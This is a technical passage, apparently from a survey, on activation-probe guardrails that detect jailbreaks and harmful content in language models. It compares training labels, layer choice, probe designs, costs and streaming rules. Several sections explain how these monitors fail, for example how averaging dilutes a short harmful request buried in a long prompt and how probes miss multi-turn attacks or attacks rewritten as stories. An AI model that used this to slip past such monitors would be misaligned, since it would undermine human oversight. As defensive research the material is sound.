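Activations take little storage space if the probe needs only one vector per example. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so 70,000 examples fit in less than 600 megabytes. If the probe trains on every token and the examples average 1,000 tokens, one layer takes almost 600 gigabytes and 32 layers take 18 terabytes. Developers therefore often store only a few layers or a subset of the data while they compare designs, then run the base model again for the final training.

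### Where the labels come from

Real jailbreaks are scarce before a product launches, so many developers have a language model write the training examples. McKenzie and colleagues, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used GPT-4o to write user messages in which a lot or very little was at stake. Their first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated every message, and the researchers discarded those with middling or uncertain ratings. Finally, they removed messages that a simple word-count classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

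The resulting probes transferred well to real conversations as measured by AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. Some of the word associations also remained after the filtering. For example, the probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

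Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe will run improved its performance, and with more examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of the monitors that read text. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o's labels.

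For jailbreaks, the training data also has to include disguised requests. For the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts from a list of permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers then varied them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages.

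A detector can miss most cases of a kind of harm that is absent from its training data. A version of PRISM trained only on instructions with openly harmful wording caught between 20% and 33% of those that are dangerous for physical reasons, such as microwaving an egg. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) identifies coverage as the deciding factor for synthetic data as well.

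Labels from subject experts would be the best reference, but they are slow and expensive to get. They matter particularly for weapons, where a layperson may not recognise a dangerous answer. Much of the research on probes uses human labels only for testing, and public datasets mostly have labels from general annotators.

A guard model can label any amount of text. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) used the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B to label several hundred thousand Chinese exchanges, then trained probes to predict those labels from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their main hand-designed probe reached an F1 of 0.941 on held-out exchanges. The guard model also labelled the held-out exchanges, so this score measures agreement with the guard model. If the guard model misses a tenth of the harmful responses,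 a probe that reproduces its labels perfectly will miss the same tenth and still score 1.

Li and Xue also tested the probe on 1,000 English examples with human labels. At the default threshold, 93% of its flags were right, but it caught only 35% of the unsafe responses, for an F1 of 0.50. With a threshold chosen to maximise F1 on this task, it scored 0.795, compared with about 0.85 for the guard models. The change of language probably accounts for part of the drop from 0.941, so this test doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the probe copying the guard's mistakes.

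The type of label may matter less when the classifier that supplies it has learned from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues compared two kinds of label for the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the yes-or-no labels of their synthetic data and probabilities from a large classifier, and found similar performance. They trained on about a quarter of their exchanges because more did not help.

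All of these labels apply to a whole prompt or exchange. As *ADTGuard* (2026) points out, they don't identify the risky tokens, which makes it harder to train a probe that has to classify a response as the model generates it.

### Which layer to read

Activations in the first layers mostly reflect individual words, and the model needs several layers to compute the meaning of a passage. On the balanced robot instructions, a probe on the input vectors did no better than chance. The best layer is usually somewhere past the middle. PRISM's cross-validation chose layer 27 of 36, 20 of 28, 26 of 48 and 41 of 64 for the four Qwen2.5 models, so a developer can't assume that the best layer number, or even the best relative depth, for one model will suit another.

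Li and Xue trained a probe on each of several layers of their 8-billion-parameter model. Probe quality rose sharply between layers 18 and 21, then levelled off. They later trained a better probe design on the full dataset of about 600,000 exchanges, again with one probe per layer. The probes on all seven layers from 18 to 24 reached an F1 above 0.97, so the choice among those layers now hardly mattered.

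Other sweeps also found small differences among layers near the best one. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe's validation F1 on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.949 to 0.964 across six layers, with the best results coming from slightly before the middle of the network. The same probes scored about 0.83 to 0.85 on the test set, so the move to new data lowered F1 far more than a poor choice among these layers would have. *D²-Monitor* (2026) reports a spread of about half a percentage point across four mid-to-late layers of a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

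A probe can also read several layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and trained a linear probe on it. This amounts to giving each layer its own set of weights and adding up the results:

$$z_t=b+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell^\top h_t^{(\ell)} .$$

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold allowed refusals on 0.1% of WildChat. Reading all layers gave a lower attack success rate, about 1.4%, than any smaller selection tested. The probe beat a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost matched one built from Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

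This was a static test on existing exchanges, none of them written to fool this probe. The result is consistent with the small differences in the single-layer sweeps, because two neighbouring layers can be equally good on their own and still miss different attacks. A little extra information may also matter more at a 0.1% false positive rate than it does for F1 on a balanced test set.

ADTGuard takes a different approach and selects layers afresh for each stage of the response, on the grounds that safety-relevant information varies with depth.

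### Linear and nonlinear probes

Because its weights are fixed, a linear probe can't learn that a fictional framing is suspicious only if the text also concerns a weapon, unless the base model already represents that combination as a direction of its own. A small neural network can learn such combinations. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in its two-layer form computes

$$z_t=w_2^\top\,g\big(W_1h_t+b_1\big)+b_2 ,$$

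where $W_1$ is a matrix of weights and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero.

At layer 21, Li and Xue's linear probe agreed with the guard model at an F1 of 0.892, and their MLP at 0.941. The gap was wider for obfuscated text, such as Chinese words replaced by homophones. They then had a language model agent search overnight for a better design. It ran 177 training trials and kept 11 changes, which raised F1 on 2,000 validation examples from 0.926 to 0.950. The final design adds 80% of an MLP's score to 20% of a linear probe's. Larger and deeper networks did not help. Some of the gain may be luck, because the agent kept whatever scored best on the same 2,000 examples.

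Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with a linear probe that was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than an MLP on all four Qwen2.5 models. Training set size probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had 600 examples, and an MLP with many more weights than that can easily overfit to chance patterns in the data. Li and Xue had enough examples to train the extra weights.

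More flexible probes also tend to gain less on new data than on data like their training set. *Beyond Linear Probes* tests classifiers that add products of the activation's components to a linear probe. At one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, these products raised F1 from 0.928 to 0.963 on validation data, but only from 0.821 to 0.829 on the test set.

*Speculative Probing* (2026) trained several probes on one safety dataset and tested them on another, WildGuardMix, without retraining. On Qwen3.5-9B, a design called MultiMax scored 80.5 on the first dataset and an MLP scored 74.1, but both fell to 69.0 on WildGuardMix. The paper's own design scored 79.0 on WildGuardMix, so a developer who picked the probe with the best score on the first dataset would have ended up with a worse one for the second.

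An MLP can compete with much larger guard models. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a six-layer MLP on Llama-3.1-8B, with more than 12 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.835 on the public safety dataset AEGIS 2.0. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 0.773. On BeaverTails, the MLP scored 0.827, below the guard model MD-Judge at 0.867.

### Learning which layers and tokens to combine

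Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, train a probe that learns which tokens and layers to use. The probe condenses the tokens within each layer into one vector, condenses the layer vectors into a single vector, and then applies a linear classifier. They compare three ways of condensing.

The simplest takes the average or the maximum of each number and has nothing to learn. The next is a weighted average with learned weights. For vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, which are the tokens in the first stage and the layers in the second, it computes

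$$s_i=\tanh(u^\top x_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad v=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i ,$$

where $u$ is a learned vector. The most expensive option is a small self-attention network, which compares the vectors with one another before pooling them.

The table gives F1 scores for probes on Llama-3.2-3B. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and Meyoyan and Del Corro tested only on those with human labels. The last column shows scores for probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat.

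| Way of condensing | Trained weights | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix to ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum | 3,000 | 0.735 | 0.828 | 0.533 |
| Learned weighted average | 100,000 | 0.805 | 0.860 | 0.648 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 0.845 | 0.886 | 0.729 |

Here the most flexible probe was also the best on unfamiliar data, so it is hard to state a general rule about flexibility. It came close to WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 0.889 on WildGuardMix and 0.708 on ToxicChat. The three options ranked in the same order on two larger base models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. All three scored at least 0.11 lower than when trained on ToxicChat itself.

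Meyoyan and Del Corro examined the layer weights the weighted average learned. For toxic prompts, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28 and no single layer dominated, which they take as evidence that safety information is distributed across the network. However, their formula makes such a result likely. Because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, no vector can get more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of another. With 28 layers plus the input vectors, one layer can get at most 21% of the weight. The same ratio limit applies to tokens, so one decisive token in a 500-token prompt can get at most 1.5% of the weight. This may be one reason self-attention did better.

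### Retraining the last layer

A third option, between a probe and a separate guard model, is to copy the base model's last layer and retrain only the copy as a classifier. The copy and the original last layer share the earlier layers, and the original still produces the answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried this on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and trained the copied layer to answer "harmful" or "not".

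For comparison, they trained standalone classifiers of several sizes on the same data. They tested the detectors on new jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and scored them across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The retrained layer performed about as well as a standalone classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the base model. The better linear probes performed between the classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6% as much.

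Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining just one. The retrained models did better on the new jailbreaks than their loss on data resembling the training set would suggest. The researchers attribute this to the larger model they are built on, whose representations seem to generalise better than those of a small classifier trained end to end.

These detectors classify only the prompt. The harmful test prompts included attacks that people had written against other classifiers, so the results don't show how well the retrained layer or the probes would detect attacks written specifically to evade them.

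### What a probe costs per token

A linear probe that reads vectors of $d$ numbers from $L$ layers takes about $2Ld$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A full language model with $N$ parameters takes roughly $2N$, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so a guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

The next table applies these formulas to a base model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The MLP has 1,024 hidden units, as in Li and Xue's design. The figure for the retrained layer excludes the appended question and assumes that each layer accounts for an equal share of the model's computation.

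| Detector | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 |
| Linear probe, all 32 layers | 262,144 |
| MLP, one layer | about 8 million |
| One retrained layer | about 500 million |
| Guard model with 4 billion parameters | about 8 billion |

Running a linear probe on every layer takes about a thirtieth as much compute as running the MLP on one layer. The guard model takes about 30,000 times as much compute as the all-layer probe. Even on a base model with 100 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers, an all-layer linear probe would need only 2 million operations per token.

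Operation counts leave out the time spent collecting activations. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed their probes on Llama-3.2-3B, one prompt at a time, with the model generating a single token. The model alone took 26 milliseconds per prompt. Adding the probe with 3,000 weights raised the total to 30 milliseconds. That probe's arithmetic is trivial, so most of the extra time probably went into gathering and pooling activations from every layer. The total was 40 milliseconds with the self-attention probe, and 123 with Llama Guard 3 run before the model.

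## From token scores to a decision: streaming output and long inputs

A probe that reads every token produces 1,000 scores for a reply of 1,000 tokens, and the guardrail has to combine them into one decision. If it acts as soon as any score exceeds the threshold, a single stray high score can block a harmless reply. Averaging all the scores reduces this risk, but then a short harmful passage in a long text barely changes the result. Most practical designs fall between these two rules.

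### One label for a whole exchange

Labels that describe whole exchanges cause a problem in training. Suppose a reply discusses laboratory glassware for 200 tokens and then explains how to make a nerve agent. If the developer copies the exchange's "harmful" label to every token, the 200 tokens about glassware also become examples of harmful text.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the consequence with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. One continues with harmful content and has the label 1, and the other stays harmless and has the label 0. Later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones, so the probe receives the same activations for the opening in both cases and has to assign it the same probability $p$. For each token of the opening, the cross-entropy of the pair is

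$$-\log p-\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=0.5$. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a logit of 0 on text that is harmless. If three out of four training exchanges with a similar opening end badly, the best value is 0.75, and a guardrail with its threshold at 0.5 would interrupt the glassware.

### Smoothing and weighting during training

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training of their probe. They first replaced each token's logit with the average over the latest $M$ tokens:

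$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad M=16 .$$

With this sliding-window mean, a high score needs support from a run of neighbouring tokens. The first 15 positions of an exchange get no score of their own because the 16-token window isn't full. If an exchange is shorter than 16 tokens, the researchers average all its token scores and make a single prediction.

The other change is to the loss. Instead of counting every position equally, they weight each one by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

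$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=M}^{T}\omega_t\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar z_t),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}} .$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the exchange, $y$ is its label, and CE is the cross-entropy for one position. The weights $\omega_t$ sum to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated they are. When $\tau$ is near 0, only the highest-scoring position counts, and when it is very large, all positions count equally. Cunningham and colleagues used $\tau = 1$.

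The next table compares this loss with a plain average for three invented exchanges, each with 120 scored positions.

| Exchange | Smoothed logits | Plain average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, harm appears late | 100 at −4, then 20 at +3 | 3.36 | 0.07 |
| Harmful, probe misses it | 120 at −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, brief false alarm | 115 at −4, 5 at +3 | 0.14 | 2.99 |

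In the first exchange, the probe scores the opening as harmless and the end as harmful, as the developer wants. The plain average penalises it heavily for the opening, while the softmax weights give the 100 opening positions less than half a percent of the total. Scoring everything low would still give a high loss, because the weights would then be equal, as in the second exchange. In the third, five badly scored positions receive 98% of the weight. That suits streaming, where one flag can cut off the rest of a reply, however well the probe scores the other tokens.

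Weighting positions by the absolute value of the logit would not work. A logit of −4 on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange would get a large weight, and training would again penalise the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes by training probes with neither, one, or both and comparing attack success rates on their collection of human-written jailbreaks. The attack success rate was highest with neither change, lower with either one alone, and lowest with both. Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer windows.

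They also tried a loss based on the highest probability so far, which resembles how a streaming guardrail works. Only the highest-scoring position passes a training signal back to the probe, which can make training difficult. Another version starts with ordinary per-token probabilities and gradually moves to the running maximum. Both versions did worse than the smoothed softmax loss.

In these comparisons, an attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. That may overstate how well all the designs work, because a flag on the last sentence comes too late if the user has already read the rest. The exchanges were at most 20,000 tokens long, so the 16-token window wasn't tested on much longer ones.

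*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) keeps the sliding window but pools the $K$ highest-scoring windows instead of using softmax weighting, which can let a single high-scoring window dominate. Several windows must therefore score high for the text to be flagged as harmful. This should reduce false alarms from isolated technical terms, but it might also help an attacker who needs only one short harmful passage.

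*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains its detector, SIREN, on complete texts, with no token-level training. During generation, the same classifier scores the text so far after each new token. This needs no rule for labelling a harmless opening, but it relies on the classifier giving sensible scores to unfinished texts.

### A different smoother at run time

In service, Cunningham and colleagues replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average:

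$$e_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1} .$$

Each new average mixes the latest logit with the previous average, and $\alpha$ sets how much the latest logit counts. The serving system stores only one number per exchange, instead of the last 16 scores that a sliding window needs. The researchers did not try the moving average during training.

The two smoothers can react very differently to the same scores. Suppose the logit has been steady at −4 and one token scores +6. The 16-token mean rises to

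$$\frac{15\times(-4)+6}{16}\approx-3.4 .$$

A moving average with $\alpha=0.5$ rises to $0.5\times6+0.5\times(-4)=+1$. With the threshold at 0, this triggers the guardrail, while the mean stays well below the threshold. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the moving average behave more like the window. For independent noise, $\alpha=2/(M+1)$, or about 0.12 for 16 tokens, smooths as much as the window does.

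| Smoother | Value after one token at +6 | Tokens at +6 needed to exceed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-token mean | −3.4 | 7 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.5$ | +1.0 | 1 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.12$ | −2.8 | 5 |

The last column shows that smoothing makes the guardrail react later to real harm. Seven tokens are about half a sentence, so the delay rarely matters for a long set of instructions but could matter for a password or a short command.

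Because of these differences, a threshold that suits the smoother used in training may be wrong for the one used at run time. The developer should run the exact run-time rule over a large set of harmless exchanges, record the highest value it reaches in each one, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of those maxima exceeds it. The maximum is the right value to record because the guardrail can fire at any token. The average's starting value can also affect the result. If the average starts at 0 and harmless tokens score −4, the first value with $\alpha=0.5$ is −2, which is higher than any later value and so becomes the recorded maximum.

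Calibration corrects the false positive rate, but it can't fix scores that no longer rank exchanges well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to the last token's activation, then scored every token and kept the maximum. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.10, and moving the threshold would not have recovered the loss.

### How averages lose a short attack

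The problem gets harder when inputs are long, because a user can paste in an entire codebase and put one harmful request inside it. Kramár and colleagues studied this for prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts, and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The long prompts surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. Harmful requests appeared at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository. The harmless prompts contained ordinary coding requests instead of attacks. The probes read only the prompt, so this experiment tests the decision at the end of prefill, not the monitoring of a reply.

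Their simplest probe averages the token scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that score +8 each, and the other 9,980 score −2. The average is

$$\frac{20\times8+9{,}980\times(-2)}{10{,}000}=-1.98 .$$

Without the attack it would be −2. No useful threshold can separate the two, because harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.02.

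An attention probe tries to avoid this dilution by learning which tokens to count. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$. Each of $H$ heads then computes a weighted average, and the probe adds the results:

$$f_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h^\top y_j}} .$$

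The learned vector $q_h$ determines a token's weight, and $v_h$ determines its score. This is more flexible than Meyoyan and Del Corro's weighted average, which limited how much more weight one token could get than another.

However, the weights still add up to 1, so each additional harmless token slightly reduces the harmful passage's weight. Suppose the probe has one head and gives each of the 20 harmful tokens $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of a harmless token. The table shows the probe's output at three prompt lengths, with the same token scores as before.

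| Prompt length | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −1.80 | +5.5 | +8 |
| 10,000 tokens | −1.98 | +0.3 | +8 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | −2.00 | −1.97 | +8 |

The attention probe works well at 1,000 tokens but hardly better than the plain mean at a million, so a developer who tests only on short prompts would not see the problem.

Dilution also affects guard models that read text, where *LongGuard* (2026) traces a similar failure. As the harmless text around a harmful passage grew, the token from which the guard model makes its decision gave less attention to the passage. When the researchers repeated the passage instead of adding harmless text, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so length alone did not cause the failure.

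*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found a compatible pattern in probes that detect false statements. On one model, taking the maximum beat taking the mean by 8.1 points of AUROC for answers of up to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points for answers of up to 1,024. The two settings also differed in their prompts and the share of false answers, so length may not explain the whole increase.

### How maxima create false alarms

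MultiMax, an architecture that Kramár and colleagues introduce, replaces each weighted average with a maximum:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{1\le j\le n}\,v_h^\top y_j .$$

Each head contributes its highest token score, which can come from a different token for each head. Adding harmless text can't lower any of these maxima, so a harmful passage counts as much in a million-token input as in a hundred-token one.

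Harmless text can raise them, though. Suppose each token has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a spurious peak high enough to trigger the guardrail. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the chance of at least one such peak is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^n .$$

The chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for 1,000 tokens, about 10% for 10,000, and 99.995% for a million. To keep false alarms at 0.1% on million-token prompts, the chance per token must be about one in a billion. The formula treats tokens as independent. In real text, peaks tend to cluster, which makes a false alarm somewhat less likely, but the risk still grows with length.

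The same arithmetic applies to streaming, because a guardrail that can act at any token is in effect using the maximum token score over the whole reply. A threshold calibrated on short replies is therefore likely to produce more false alarms on long ones.

### Rolling windows and the long-prompt results

The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments combines attention with short windows. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging the scores in every window of a fixed length and taking the highest average. The Google DeepMind version uses an attention-weighted average within each window of $w=10$ tokens. For one head, with $s_j=q^\top y_j$ and $v_j=v^\top y_j$,

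$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}e^{s_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}e^{s_j}},\qquad f_{\text{rolling}}=\max_t \bar v_t .$$

The harmful passage now shares attention weight with at most nine other tokens, however long the prompt is. Averaging over the window also filters out some spurious peaks, but a single odd token can still dominate the average if the probe gives it a high attention weight. For example, if one token scores +6 and the other nine score −4, the window average is −3 with equal weights, but +2.9 if the odd token gets 20 times the weight of each neighbour.

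The next table gives the results on long prompts. The moving-average probe is trained the same way as the mean probe. At run time it takes the highest value of a moving average with $\alpha=0.5$, a rule that Kramár and colleagues adopted from Anthropic's work on classifiers that need little compute.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
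| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard model | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a guard model | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the attacks, as expected from dilution. The attention probe missed seven attacks in eight and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues describe its problem on long inputs as triggering too often.

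Switching the linear probe's run-time rule from a mean to the maximum of a moving average eliminated almost all its missed attacks, but the probe then flagged more than one in eight harmless prompts. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every attack but flagged four out of five harmless prompts, so it would be useless as a guardrail at that threshold. This may be partly because each extra head adds another maximum that harmless text can raise. Chance also played a role, since MultiMax results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

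The thresholds also put maximum-based probes at a disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on short prompts, minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. When they gave misses a fifth of their previous weight, which favours higher thresholds, the 20-head probe flagged 23% of harmless long prompts instead of 82% and still missed fewer than 1% of the long attacks. A developer could go further and calibrate the threshold on harmless long prompts, which takes much less compute than training on them because it only requires running the finished probe.

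The rolling probe was the best compromise among the hand-designed probes trained on short prompts. It missed half as many long attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a guard model, but it flagged more harmless prompts. The reported miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If so, the probe's 3.03% miss rate is seven misses, and the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 1% to 6%. The test also hid requests in only one way, inside code from elsewhere, and a request that blends into its surroundings might be harder to detect.

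A false positive rate of 1.23% is far too high for blocking prompts outright. When misses were given less weight, the rolling probe flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts and missed 9.96% of attacks. Even at that rate, it would be better suited to sending prompts to a second classifier than to blocking them. Handling length also did little to help with other kinds of unfamiliar input, and the rolling probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories.

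On short inputs, the choice of rule matters less and the ranking can change. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 public classification datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B. The plain attention probe reached a median AUROC of 0.975, slightly higher than the versions with MultiMax, which reached 0.969. They suggest that attention may be the best choice when live traffic resembles the training data.

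Even this doesn't always hold. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes to reproduce a guard model's labels for completed replies, and attention did consistently worse than a plain mean. Those probes read the distances from each activation to a set of reference activations, so the result may not carry over to probes that read activations directly.

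### The cost of training on long prompts

The attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks once its training data included long prompts, so its design can handle them. The obstacle is the cost of training on long prompts, which Kramár and colleagues report was 22 times that of training on short ones.

Most of the extra cost of training on long prompts came from moving data. At 8 kilobytes per vector, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. The researchers normally load the whole training set into the accelerators' memory once and go over it 1,000 times. With long prompts the activations no longer fit, so the system has to keep moving them in and out during training. Optimising this process raised accelerator utilisation about fivefold, but training still cost 22 times as much as it did with short prompts.

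The attention probe trained on long prompts scored 2.38% on a combined measure of error over all the test sets, and the rolling probe scored 2.64%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from random starting weights. A developer who trains one final probe might accept the extra compute of training on long prompts to get fewer misses on them. The rolling probe is more practical for a team that wants to compare hundreds of designs.

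### Updating an attention probe one token at a time

An attention probe averages over every token so far. Kramár and colleagues show that the system can update this average for each new token using two stored numbers per head, without going back over the earlier text.

In the base model's own attention, every new token brings a new query, which the model compares with the keys of all earlier tokens. The probe's query $q$ is fixed after training, so the weight $e^{s_j}$ of an earlier token never changes before normalisation. The system only has to keep the running total of these weights, $Z_n=\sum_{j\le n}e^{s_j}$, and the current weighted average $A_n$. When token $n+1$ arrives with attention score $s_{n+1}$ and value $v_{n+1}$, the update is

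$$Z_{n+1}=Z_n+e^{s_{n+1}},\qquad \beta=\frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}},\qquad A_{n+1}=A_n+\beta\,(v_{n+1}-A_n) .$$

For example, suppose the total weight so far is 1,000 and the average is −2. A new token arrives with weight 250 and value +8. The total becomes 1,250, the new token's share $\beta$ is 0.2, and the average moves a fifth of the way from −2 to +8, which brings it to 0. A full recalculation would give the same result. The update has the same form as the exponential moving average, except that $\beta$ varies from token to token. Because $\beta$ also tends to shrink as the text gets longer, this average is still subject to dilution.

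One numerical precaution is necessary. A score of 89 already makes $e^{s}$ too large for a standard 32-bit number. The system therefore stores the logarithm $\ell_n=\log Z_n$ and updates it by

$$\ell_{n+1}=m+\log\!\left(e^{\ell_n-m}+e^{s_{n+1}-m}\right),\qquad m=\max(\ell_n,s_{n+1}).$$

Neither exponent is ever above 0, so nothing overflows. The new token's share is then $\beta=e^{s_{n+1}-\ell_{n+1}}$.

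With ten heads, the system stores 20 numbers per exchange, however long the text is, and can discard each activation after use. A rolling probe stores the attention scores and values of the last ten tokens and the highest window average so far. MultiMax stores only the highest score so far for each head.

The choice of rule also determines whether the score can fall during a reply. A MultiMax or rolling score cannot, but the running average of an attention probe can cross the threshold and later fall back below it.

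### Searching for architectures automatically

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for better ways to combine token scores. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, tests the new versions, and builds on those that score best. The search started from a plain attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs.

The search arrived at maxima by itself. An early successful design was a MultiMax probe that replaced the simple sum over heads with learned weights. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature over the whole prompt. It also multiplies the features by learned gates, which can strengthen or weaken each one depending on the token. Some late programs contained obscure comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the researchers' instructions asked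 for crazy suggestions.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. The gain was smaller in the final comparison, after retraining on the full training mixture, when the combined error fell by a little over a quarter, from 3.53% to 2.53%. They think some of the early progress in the search came from lucky random starting weights, and they reduced this noise by training each candidate several times.

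The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts, slightly worse than the rolling probe on both counts. It also benefited from a search score that included long prompts, even though the training data did not. Across all the test sets, the two designs performed almost equally. In simulated repeats of training 100 probes of each kind and keeping the best, the rolling probe did better 51% of the time.

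## Blocking a request or stopping a response: the detector in the request path

A guardrail that reads activations can act before the user sees the first word of a reply, or while the model is still writing it. When it acts and what it does determine how much harmful text an attacker gets and how much a false alarm disrupts an ordinary user's work.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks for a thriller scene in which a chemist explains her work. A server that checks both the prompt and the reply handles the request in these steps.

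1. The engine runs the whole prompt through the model (prefill), and the detector scores the prompt's activations.
2. If the score is above the threshold for prompts, the guardrail acts and the user gets none of the reply. Otherwise, the server samples the first token.
3. The engine feeds that token back into the model. This decode step produces the token's activation, which the detector scores, and the next token.
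4. The server updates the running score for the reply. If the guardrail doesn't trigger, the server releases the token and repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. If the guardrail does trigger, the server stops generating and carries out the action the developer has chosen.

The model computes a token's activation in the decode step after it chooses the token. To check every token before the user sees it, the server has to hold each one back for a step, typically a few hundredths of a second.

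The detector itself adds little delay. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group, 2026) describes an open-source probe that reads three layers of the base model. In the report's tests, which used prompts of 8,192 tokens and 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, scoring the prompt increased the time to the first token by about 1% to 2%, and scoring during decode increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%.

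A detector can sometimes predict a jailbreak from the prompt alone. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes on the input's activations can give precise warnings that a jailbreak will succeed, although behaviour over long outputs was harder to predict. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found stronger and steadier signs of risk in the activations of generated tokens than in those of the jailbreak prompt. For instance, the thriller request may remain ambiguous until the chemist starts listing quantities.

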